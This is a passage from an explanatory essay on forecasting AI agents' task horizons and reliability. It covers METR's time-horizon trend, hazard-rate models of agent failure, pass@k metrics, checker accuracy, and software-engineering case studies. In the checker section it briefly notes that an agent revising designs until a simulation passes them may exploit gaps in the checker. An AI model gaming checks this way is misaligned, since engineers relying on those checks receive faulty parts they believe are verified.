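Researchers can estimate a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans or from how AI agents perform on it. A task that most agents fail is probably hard, and an agent that passes hard tasks is probably capable. Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods used in educational testing, uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together.

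Nguyen and Fithian applied these methods to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their model, the log odds of success are *α* − *βθ*, where *θ* is the difficulty of the task. They estimate the shape of the curve relating *θ* to human time from the data, and allow individual tasks and families of tasks to lie above or below it. METR's formula is the special case in which the curve is a straight line, so that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

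The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks of 2 minutes, so an agent with a 2-minute horizon needs only a slight improvement to reach a 30-minute horizon. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

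To check whether the bend was real, the two statisticians repeatedly fitted their models on four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. The models scored better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, so the finding changes the horizon estimates for 2026 very little.

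It does not overturn the trend either. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each leading AI system's estimated ability, *α*, in place of its horizon and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical (*R*² = 0.996). METR's line seems to track general ability on these tasks very well, even in the range where reading it in minutes is misleading. The larger concern is that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. If the curve flattens, agents could move quickly from one-week tasks to one-month tasks, but if it steepens, they could remain at one-week tasks for years.

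Task difficulty can also be used to estimate how long a task takes humans. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks using only records of which models passed them. It then fits a line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on the METR tasks. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation. *BRIDGE* uses this line to estimate human times for tasks in benchmarks without exact timings, such as SWE-bench Verified.

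This could save a forecaster a great deal of money, because paying specialists to attempt 32-hour tasks is expensive. But if tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult as tasks that take them 30, a forecaster cannot use difficulty to estimate human times within that range. The scale also needs tasks that some agents pass and others fail. Agents failed nearly all of Son and colleagues' engineering briefs, so a forecaster cannot tell from those results which briefs are harder. Partial scores, such as the number of limits that a bracket meets, would be more informative.

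A third way to rank tasks is by how much time and money it takes to find out whether an attempt works. This affects both how developers train a model and how easily an agent can test and fix its own work. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, has driven much of the progress in coding and math, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the technique is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

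A port with a good test suite would be near the easy end of this scale. A bracket that a simulation can check would be somewhat harder, and one that has to survive a test rig harder still. A decision about which product to build would be near the far end, since it may take years to prove right or wrong. If a port and a design that only the test rig can confirm each took a person a day, they would be equally difficult when measured by human time. Ranking tasks by how hard it is to get feedback gives only a rough order, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it, but it helps in deciding whether the software trend is likely to be too optimistic for a given task.

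### Unrealistic tasks and other fields

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He mainly objects that the tasks are contrived, and much of his evidence is METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. He also criticizes METR for comparing AI systems with a small and biased sample of people.

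METR agrees with much of this. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate jobs. Naam stresses that horizons have been far shorter on companies' own research tasks.

Some of these objections matter less, however, for well-specified engineering. Automatic scoring is not a defect in METR's tasks if the forecast is about brackets that a simulation will also check automatically. A more serious problem is that METR's tasks lack tight resource limits and penalties for mistakes. The jet-engine bracket has a mass limit of 1 kg, and a single misplaced hole makes it useless. An agent could do well on METR's suite and still be bad at work like that.

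METR's suite contains no mechanical design tasks. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It may therefore be reasonable to assume, as a first guess, that horizons in another field double as fast as they do in software, but not that they are the same length.

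In some fields a horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own work on video understanding, where human time had little to do with whether AI systems succeeded. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In METR's formula, the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*), and *β* is close to zero when human time predicts little. The horizon then becomes extremely sensitive to small changes. If *α* rises by 0.3, an agent with *β* = 0.6 gets a horizon about 1.4 times as long. With *β* = 0.1, the same small improvement makes the horizon eight times as long, which would appear on the chart as a large jump.

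A firm that wants to use human completion time to measure the difficulty of its own bracket designs can first test whether agents fail more often on the briefs that take its engineers longer. It would need to time its engineers on a few dozen briefs, covering both short and long tasks, and run several agents on the same briefs. If failures don't rise with human time, the firm needs another measure of difficulty, perhaps the number of loads or the number of parts that have to fit together.

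### Do equal steps matter?

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" require an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. On the Celsius scale, for example, a degree is the same difference in temperature everywhere. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Every available measure captures something related to capability, but the relation may be distorted in ways nobody can see. The flat range between 2 and 30 minutes is a concrete example.

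If the objection is right, it rules out some popular claims, such as that AI became exactly twice as capable in a certain year. It matters less for a forecast with a fixed target. Whether agents will succeed on 80% of week-long software tasks by 2028 is a factual question, and forecasting the answer requires only that horizons continue to follow a predictable path over time, which they could do even if the steps along the way are unequal.

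The straight line in METR's chart shows how quickly agents progressed through the range of task lengths that METR has measured. Extending it to longer tasks assumes that the next doublings will take about as long as the past ones did. The forecast will fail if further doublings suddenly become harder, and METR's data contain no tasks long enough to test for this. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability don't solve the problem, because they come from the same tasks.

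### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a firm wants to know when an agent will succeed 80% of the time at well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week. Assume that the best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(40 / 3.1) ≈ 3.7.

Multiplying by a doubling time and counting from early May 2026 gives a date.

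| Doubling time | Basis | 40 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | End of March 2027 |
| 3.6 months | Midway between METR's trends since 2023 and since 2024 | June 2027 |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | September 2027 |
| 197 days | METR's trend since 2019 | May 2028 |
| 207 days | Slightly slower than METR's trend since 2019 | June 2028 |

The dates span about fifteen months, although the starting point and target are the same for all of them. Even the slowest pace reaches the target before the end of 2028.

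An error in the starting point has a smaller effect unless it is very large. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, which leaves 3.3 doublings. The date then moves forward by about six weeks at 3.6 months per doubling, or eleven weeks at 207 days. If the human times are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the date moves by about four months at the faster pace or eight at the slower. Jonas Moss, in a February 2026 post cited by Nguyen and Fithian, claims a larger error, with METR's 80% horizons off by an order of magnitude. A tenfold error would move the date by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months each.

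The calculation also makes assumptions that no choice of starting point can fix:

- The doubling time stays constant. It would shorten if AI systems speed up their own development, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. It would lengthen if money, computing power or ideas began to run short.
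- The 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, on which METR's doubling times are based. METR finds that the two trends have been very similar.
- Tasks of 40 hours continue the pattern of shorter ones. They lie beyond the longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.
- The firm's tasks are as self-contained and as easy to score as METR's.
- An 80% success rate is enough. At 99% the horizon would be much shorter.

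The first of these assumptions is the easiest to check as new results come in. The best 80% horizon should be about 31 hours by May 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, but only about 10 or 11 hours if it doubles every 207 days. A test with enough long tasks could distinguish between these two rates.

There is already some indirect evidence for autumn 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks with item-response methods, has tended to rise by about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with the companies' own figures, and his ratios imply 80% horizons of roughly six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's. A horizon of 3.1 hours in May would grow to about eight hours by October at the faster pace and about five at the slower pace. The estimates of six to nine hours fit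 the faster pace somewhat better, but the five-point rule of thumb comes from older models and is too imprecise to show which pace is right.

These dates don't apply directly to brackets. If the 80% horizon for mechanical design were a hundredth of the one for software and grew at the same rate, it would need 6.6 more doublings than software to reach 40 hours. That would add two years if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and nearly four years if it doubled every 207 days. The gap between the fields could affect the date for a bracket more than the choice between METR's fast and slow trends does.

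## From succeeding half the time to succeeding almost always

An agent that succeeds on 80% of week-long software tasks still fails one in five. A firm that wants to stop rechecking every bracket an agent designs needs a success rate nearer 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. A forecaster has to infer it from the 50% and 80% horizons, and the estimate depends on how the forecaster assumes agents fail.

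Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the assumption matters. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relays a post by the academic Ethan Mollick. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, three reasonable curves give 99% horizons of 14, 4 and 2 minutes.

### A constant chance of failure

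The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, where a minute means the amount of work that a skilled person does in a minute. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a roughly constant one. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive sample decays with time, and the 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is the agent's half-life. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

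*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

If an agent has an independent 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting two days' work right. This is why an agent that can complete a one-day task half the time will complete a two-day task less often.

To find the horizon for a success rate *q*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *q* and solve:

*t* = *T*₅₀ × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Beyond that, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours, so its 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes and its 99.9% horizon 83 seconds.

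Ord also converts these ratios into waiting times. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about two more years. With METR's 131-day doubling time, the wait for 99% falls to about 2.2 years, and each additional nine takes about 14 more months.

The early evidence for a constant hazard was only suggestive. Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own, although his has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. He did no formal test and asked for one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, while a constant hazard would give 0.32. Ord considered the difference within the noise. The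 gap is wider for Mythos Preview. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. If its true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the gap is even wider.

The constant-hazard model also fits people poorly. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling strong and weak performers could explain the result, because it produces a slower decline even if each person's hazard is constant.

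### A chance of failure that falls

Hamilton (2026) did the formal test with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1. It rises when *k* is above 1, as for a car part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1, so whatever has survived the start will probably keep going. Hamilton fitted the formula to METR's data and found *k* below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower hazards overall, but *k* showed no trend with a model's size or ability.

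This changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably do not have a half-life. He gave little weight to the better fit itself, because an extra parameter always improves a fit. He was convinced because the parameter fell on the same side of 1 for every model.

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower *k* does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. High reliability is therefore harder to reach than Ord first thought, because an agent succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

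METR's logistic curve also allows for a hazard that falls on long tasks. Two points determine the curve for Mythos Preview, a 50% success rate at 16 hours (log odds of 0) and an 80% success rate at 3 hours 6 minutes (log odds of 1.39). The two lengths are 2.37 doublings apart, so each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by 0.585. A 99% success rate requires log odds of 4.60, which the curve reaches 7.85 doublings below 16 hours, at about 4 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same two points has *k* = 0.69.

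| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree at a 90% success rate but diverge above it. They can differ much more when fitted to all of an agent's results. In one of Ord's examples, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The existing data do not favor either curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. He estimates that telling them apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but his main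 conclusion is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain."

Neither curve is very reliable that far from the data. With *k* = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the Weibull formula implies that skilled people succeed 99% of the time only on tasks lasting less than a tenth of a second.

The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the readings. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were really 32 hours and its 80% horizon were unchanged, the constant-hazard estimate at 99% would double to 28 minutes, but the logistic estimate would drop from 4 minutes to 50 seconds because the curve through the two readings would be flatter. Errors in analysis can also change the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) traces the correction of March 2026 to a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. Fixing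 it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut to Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, with the 80% horizon unchanged, would raise the logistic estimate from 4 minutes to 7.

A 99% horizon may not exist. Hamilton objects that the logistic curve has the failure rate approach zero on easy tasks, while real systems keep some background rate of random error. If an agent misreads 2% of briefs regardless of their length, its success rate can't exceed 98% even on the shortest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems supports this objection, although it rests mostly on older models. It suggests that an agent that falls short of 99% success on 30-minute tasks may well fall short on 2-minute tasks too.

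### Late mistakes or hard tasks

A falling hazard could mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they get further into a task. It could also result from METR's curve combining many different tasks. Suppose that, for some agent, half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict 28% success on four-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 45%, because nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easy half. The overall hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

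Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The ratio for Mythos Preview is 0.19, so all three remain possible. Hamilton's result that *k* is below 1 describes the pooled curve. It doesn't show how the hazard changes within a task, and neither would more data of the same kind.

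Running the same task twice helps show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because both require surviving two hours of the same risk. If the hazard falls within a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first hour of a new run, so the single task that is as hard to complete as two one-hour runs is more than two hours long. If the hazard rises, that task is less than two hours long.

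Zhao applied this test to the individual runs METR has published, covering 20 models on the newer suite and 33 on the older one. No model's 95% confidence interval indicated a falling hazard, and the intervals for the five strongest models on the older suite all indicated a rising one. GPT-5, for example, was as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at a task as on one attempt at a task only 1.23 times as long.

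The result is weaker on the newer suite. Runs launched together can fail together, for instance because of a server fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. He could do this for five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five still showed a rising hazard. When he used every pair of runs but only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten showed one. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao states these assumptions, but an independent check would be useful because the preprint has a single author and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and coding.

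Even if the numbers hold, they have two possible explanations. Errors may compound, making agents more likely to fail as a task goes on. Or the time a task takes humans may predict its difficulty so poorly that each agent nearly always solves some tasks of a given length and nearly always fails others. Nguyen and Fithian's figures, which Zhao cites, fit the second explanation. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs on a METR task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Researchers would have to vary the length of the same task to separate the two explanations.

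*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with artificial tasks. In one, an agent follows a hidden chain of links and has to inspect each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on eight, and 13% on sixteen. A constant hazard would have given about 76% on sixteen, so the hazard must have risen in this case, although the percentages look like they come from only 15 trials each.

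A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of task type and model. Mittal nevertheless argues that the chance of failure generally rises during a run, because the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so that share would fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The paper's projections for well-known benchmarks are best ignored, because one gives 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, when 0.61⁸ is only 2%.

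A forecast of when agents will reliably design brackets depends more on why they fail than on the shape of the curve. If their errors are random, their success rate should rise gradually to 99% as errors become rarer. If they always fail on certain briefs, such as those with a load on a slanted face, they will reach 99% when developers fix those cases, and a smooth trend is a poor guide to when that will happen.

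### One success in several attempts, or success every time

Researchers summarize repeated runs in two ways that look almost identical in print. "Pass@*k*" is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^*k*" is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a single task with success rate *p*, and independent attempts,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

The two agents from the first section each succeed on 80% of brackets, but agent A always succeeds on the same ones, while agent B's successes are random. With five attempts per bracket, agent A scores 80% on both pass@5 and pass^5, while agent B scores 99.97% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5. Because a larger *k* can raise an agent's pass@*k* score and lower its pass^*k* score, forecasters should always specify which measure they are quoting.

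Raising an agent's average success rate to the power *k* gives the share of tasks on which it will succeed in all *k* attempts only if every task is equally difficult for it. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a test of agents on simulated customer-service requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail requests and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of requests. If the requests had all been equally difficult for it, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 0.61⁸, or 2%, of them. Most of the 25% must be requests that the model almost never gets wrong.

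METR's tasks show the same pattern in a milder form. In a preprint cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría finds that the 50% horizon for four successes in four runs is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. At the preprint's ratio, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 7 hours for four successes in a row.

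Some analyses discard information about how reliably a model solves each task. *BRIDGE* counts a task as solved if a model succeeds in at least half of its runs, so it treats a task the model passes three times in six the same as one it passes every time.

### Whether agents are becoming more consistent

A model's average score can rise without its results becoming more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where the settings allowed it, so most remaining differences between runs came from sources such as server load and rounding.

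To measure robustness, the researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of data. The robustness score for each type of change is the success rate with the change divided by the success rate without it. To measure predictability, they asked each agent after a task how confident it was. They then checked whether agents that claim 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and whether agents are more confident on the tasks they get right.

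In total there are twelve measures. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety.

Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while average success rose much more. The pieces moved at different speeds:

- Agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but rewording an instruction still changed many models' results.
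- Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates. On GAIA, however, confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it became worse.
- Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary more. A simpler factor is probably how they score consistency. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so a weak model can look consistent.

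Like the software benchmarks, τ-bench sometimes graded answers incorrectly. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised average success and predictability, since the benchmark had been marking confident, correct answers as wrong. It did not reliably raise consistency, so inconsistent results seem to come more from the agents than from the answer key, at least on this small set.

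Khanal and colleagues measured how success varies with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and grouped them into four bands by estimated human time, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software. With the standard software, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and was 52.1% on the longest.

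The decline differed greatly by field. On a score that gives partial credit, software fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks that take a person equally long needed 15 to 25.

A model's rank on short tasks also did not predict its rank on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but scored only 66.7% on the longest. MiniMax M2.5 scored 93.9% on the shortest and 82.8% on the longest. Giving agents a notepad for their own observations did not improve long-task scores for any of the ten models, although it ought to help on such tasks.

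Khanal and colleagues also claim that reliability falls faster than a constant hazard would predict. Their calculation treats each band as twice as long as the one before, but the bands grow much faster than that in human time, the measure METR uses. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of tasks of up to 5 minutes. If its hazard per human minute were constant, as in Ord's first model, it would succeed on at most 17% of tasks of 2 hours or more. It succeeded on 79.8% of them, so its reliability fell much more slowly than that model predicts.

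None of these tests includes a bracket or any other mechanical part, so a firm would have to measure consistency on its own briefs.

### What a checker adds

When a firm lets an agent retry until a result passes a check, the reliability of that result depends on the checker as well as the agent. Suppose 60% of attempts are right, and the checker passes every right result and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 60 right results and 2 wrong ones, so 96.8% of accepted results are right.

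Retries raise the chance of getting an accepted result from 62% with one attempt to 94.5% with three. They don't raise the share of accepted results that are right, because each new attempt has the same mix of right and wrong results and the checker makes mistakes at the same rates. To raise that share, the firm needs a better checker or a better agent. If the checker passes only 0.5% of wrong results, 99.7% of accepted results are right.

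The effect is easiest to calculate in odds. As before, *p* is the share of attempts that are right, and *r* and *a* are the checker's rates of false rejection and false acceptance. The odds that an accepted result is right are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) / *a*.

A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. A checker that rejects no good results (*r* = 0) and passes 5% of wrong ones (*a* = 5%) multiplies those odds by 20, to 30 to 1. Reaching 99%, or 99 to 1, requires a checker that passes at most 1.5% of wrong results. If the agent is right 90% of the time, a checker that passes 9% of wrong results is enough. Rejecting good results mostly means more retries, but it also lowers the odds, because wrong results then make up a larger share of what passes.

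This assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every brief. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents are closer to the opposite extreme, where they always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. At that extreme, retries do harm, because the agent finishes the briefs it can do on the first attempt, and every later attempt is another chance for a wrong design to pass the checker. The table compares the two extremes for an agent that is right 60% of the time on average, assuming that each wrong design has an independent chance of passing.

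| Attempts allowed | Checker passes | Accepted results that are right, same chance on every brief | Accepted results that are right, always or never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of wrong results | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% of wrong results | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.7% | 96.8% |

With unlimited attempts, the right-hand column falls to 60%, the agent's success rate without any checker. A firm can avoid most of this drop by allowing the agent two or three attempts before giving the brief to an engineer. It can also run a sample of briefs several times to learn which extreme its agent is closer to.

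Checking a long job in stages helps more than checking it once at the end. An agent with a 16-hour half-life completes a 16-hour task half the time. If the task is divided into 16 one-hour stages, the agent has a 95.8% chance of completing each stage on the first attempt. With a perfect checker and up to three attempts per stage, it completes all 16 correctly 99.9% of the time. If the checker passes 5% of faulty stages, that success rate falls to about 96.5%. Mittal recommends such checks because agents seldom recover from early mistakes. The checks work only if the job divides into stages that can be tested separately, and the Second Thoughts essay doubts that large projects do.

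An agent that sees each verdict and revises its design until one passes may also end up exploiting a gap in the simulation, even without intending to cheat. The 5% measured on ordinary mistakes would then be too low. A checker that never measures hole positions will pass every bracket whose only fault is a misplaced hole, no matter how rarely it errs on stress or mass.

A firm therefore has to test its checker as carefully as its agent. To show that the checker passes no more than 0.5% of wrong results, the firm needs to test it on about 600 faulty designs, and the checker must reject them all. Engineers can make faulty designs quickly by altering good brackets, but the agent's own failed attempts are a better test because they contain the kinds of faults the checker will have to catch.

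## Where systems stand in software engineering

In early 2026, agents that had a test suite did software work that would take people months. They could check their work by running the tests thousands of times at almost no cost. Yet in October, agents at OpenAI working on their own failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Forecasters who start from the first result will give dates years earlier than those who start from the second.

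### Large projects that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, gave agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and tools, then used his own program to coordinate the agents. He estimates that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, the result was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The agents tended to stop early, so Greenblatt had to nudge them to continue. He also had to remind them to clean up their code.

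Agents can do months of useful work without completing a task that takes months. Even if a project needed only three person-years and the agents did 12 months of it, they finished a third. That would not count as a success under a rule that the new program must do everything the old one did. Greenblatt doesn't name the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates, but he also draws on other people's demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

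He tentatively estimated from these cases that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years as of March 1, 2026. The estimate covers only software that is easy to check and needs no new ideas, and it assumes that agents can spend about as much as a human would cost. It is around 20 times METR's figure, whereas he had expected a factor of four.

Greenblatt attributes this to the agent's ability to write tests and then work against them for a very long time. When it makes a mistake, a test fails and the agent fixes the problem. Ord's half-life formula assumes that the first serious error ends the run, but here most errors only delay the agent. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of the horizon on such tasks to come more easily than the last, because an agent that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes could in principle keep going indefinitely.

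Easy checking also helps during training, since developers can automatically reward a model for results that pass. Greenblatt thinks this matters less than letting the agent check its own work. He thinks agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the developer can check, and that performance drops less between those and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

The method works under fairly narrow conditions:

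- The agent can improve the program in small steps, and a failed test shows what needs fixing.
- A good test suite is not too hard to write, and running it is cheap.
- The agent can do everything through text commands, without looking at a screen or using a mouse.

Software that runs across many machines or depends on clever algorithms fits these conditions less well. Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task with an already well-optimized starting point. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly through small adjustments, because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

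Agents can also struggle to write the tests. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* gives them code from 11 real projects with important tests removed, and asks them to write tests for a behavior that the prompt deliberately describes only in general terms. The best models scored under 45% on the 90 tasks, though that figure probably predates the newest models. An agent that writes weak tests can spend weeks improving its program to pass them without making it do what it should.

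A port largely avoids this difficulty, because the old program supplies the right answer for any input. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, from a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. In the most ambitious port, agents rebuilt STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The original has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and the new version is in Rust, a newer language. The team ran both programs on 10,000 short yeast sequences, and the programs gave the same result for 99.815% of those read from one end and 99.883% of those read from both ends.

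Whether this port succeeded depends on the specification. It failed if the new program has to match the old one exactly, but passed if a difference of 0.2% is acceptable. At the single-end rate, more than 90,000 results would differ on 50 million sequences. Somebody who knows the biology has to decide whether those differences matter, and The Decoder reports that the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. Much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying it.

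The gains were still large. Another of the eight projects combined 15 quality-control tools into one program and cut the time for a run from more than 15.5 hours to less than 15 minutes. But readers can't work out a success rate from eight published projects, because they don't know how many similar attempts the teams abandoned.

Greenblatt gives reasons not to extend these results too far. He doubts that better coordination software would close most of the gap between METR's suite and tasks that are easy to check, because the models run into real limits on the METR tasks that remain unsolved. He finds their judgment poor, even about code quality on very well-specified projects, and thinks it is improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He suspects judgment comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, where progress may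 be two to three times slower than overall progress. He has also seen agents do "a lot of stupid stuff" while trying to automate research.

### Ordinary work at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI give agents whatever work they need done that day, so their requests are a much less selected sample. OpenAI estimated in a November 2026 report that from March to October, agents' success rate without help doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

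The rates vary widely by kind of work. Some figures in the table come from OpenAI's report, and the others come from two news accounts of it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
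| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

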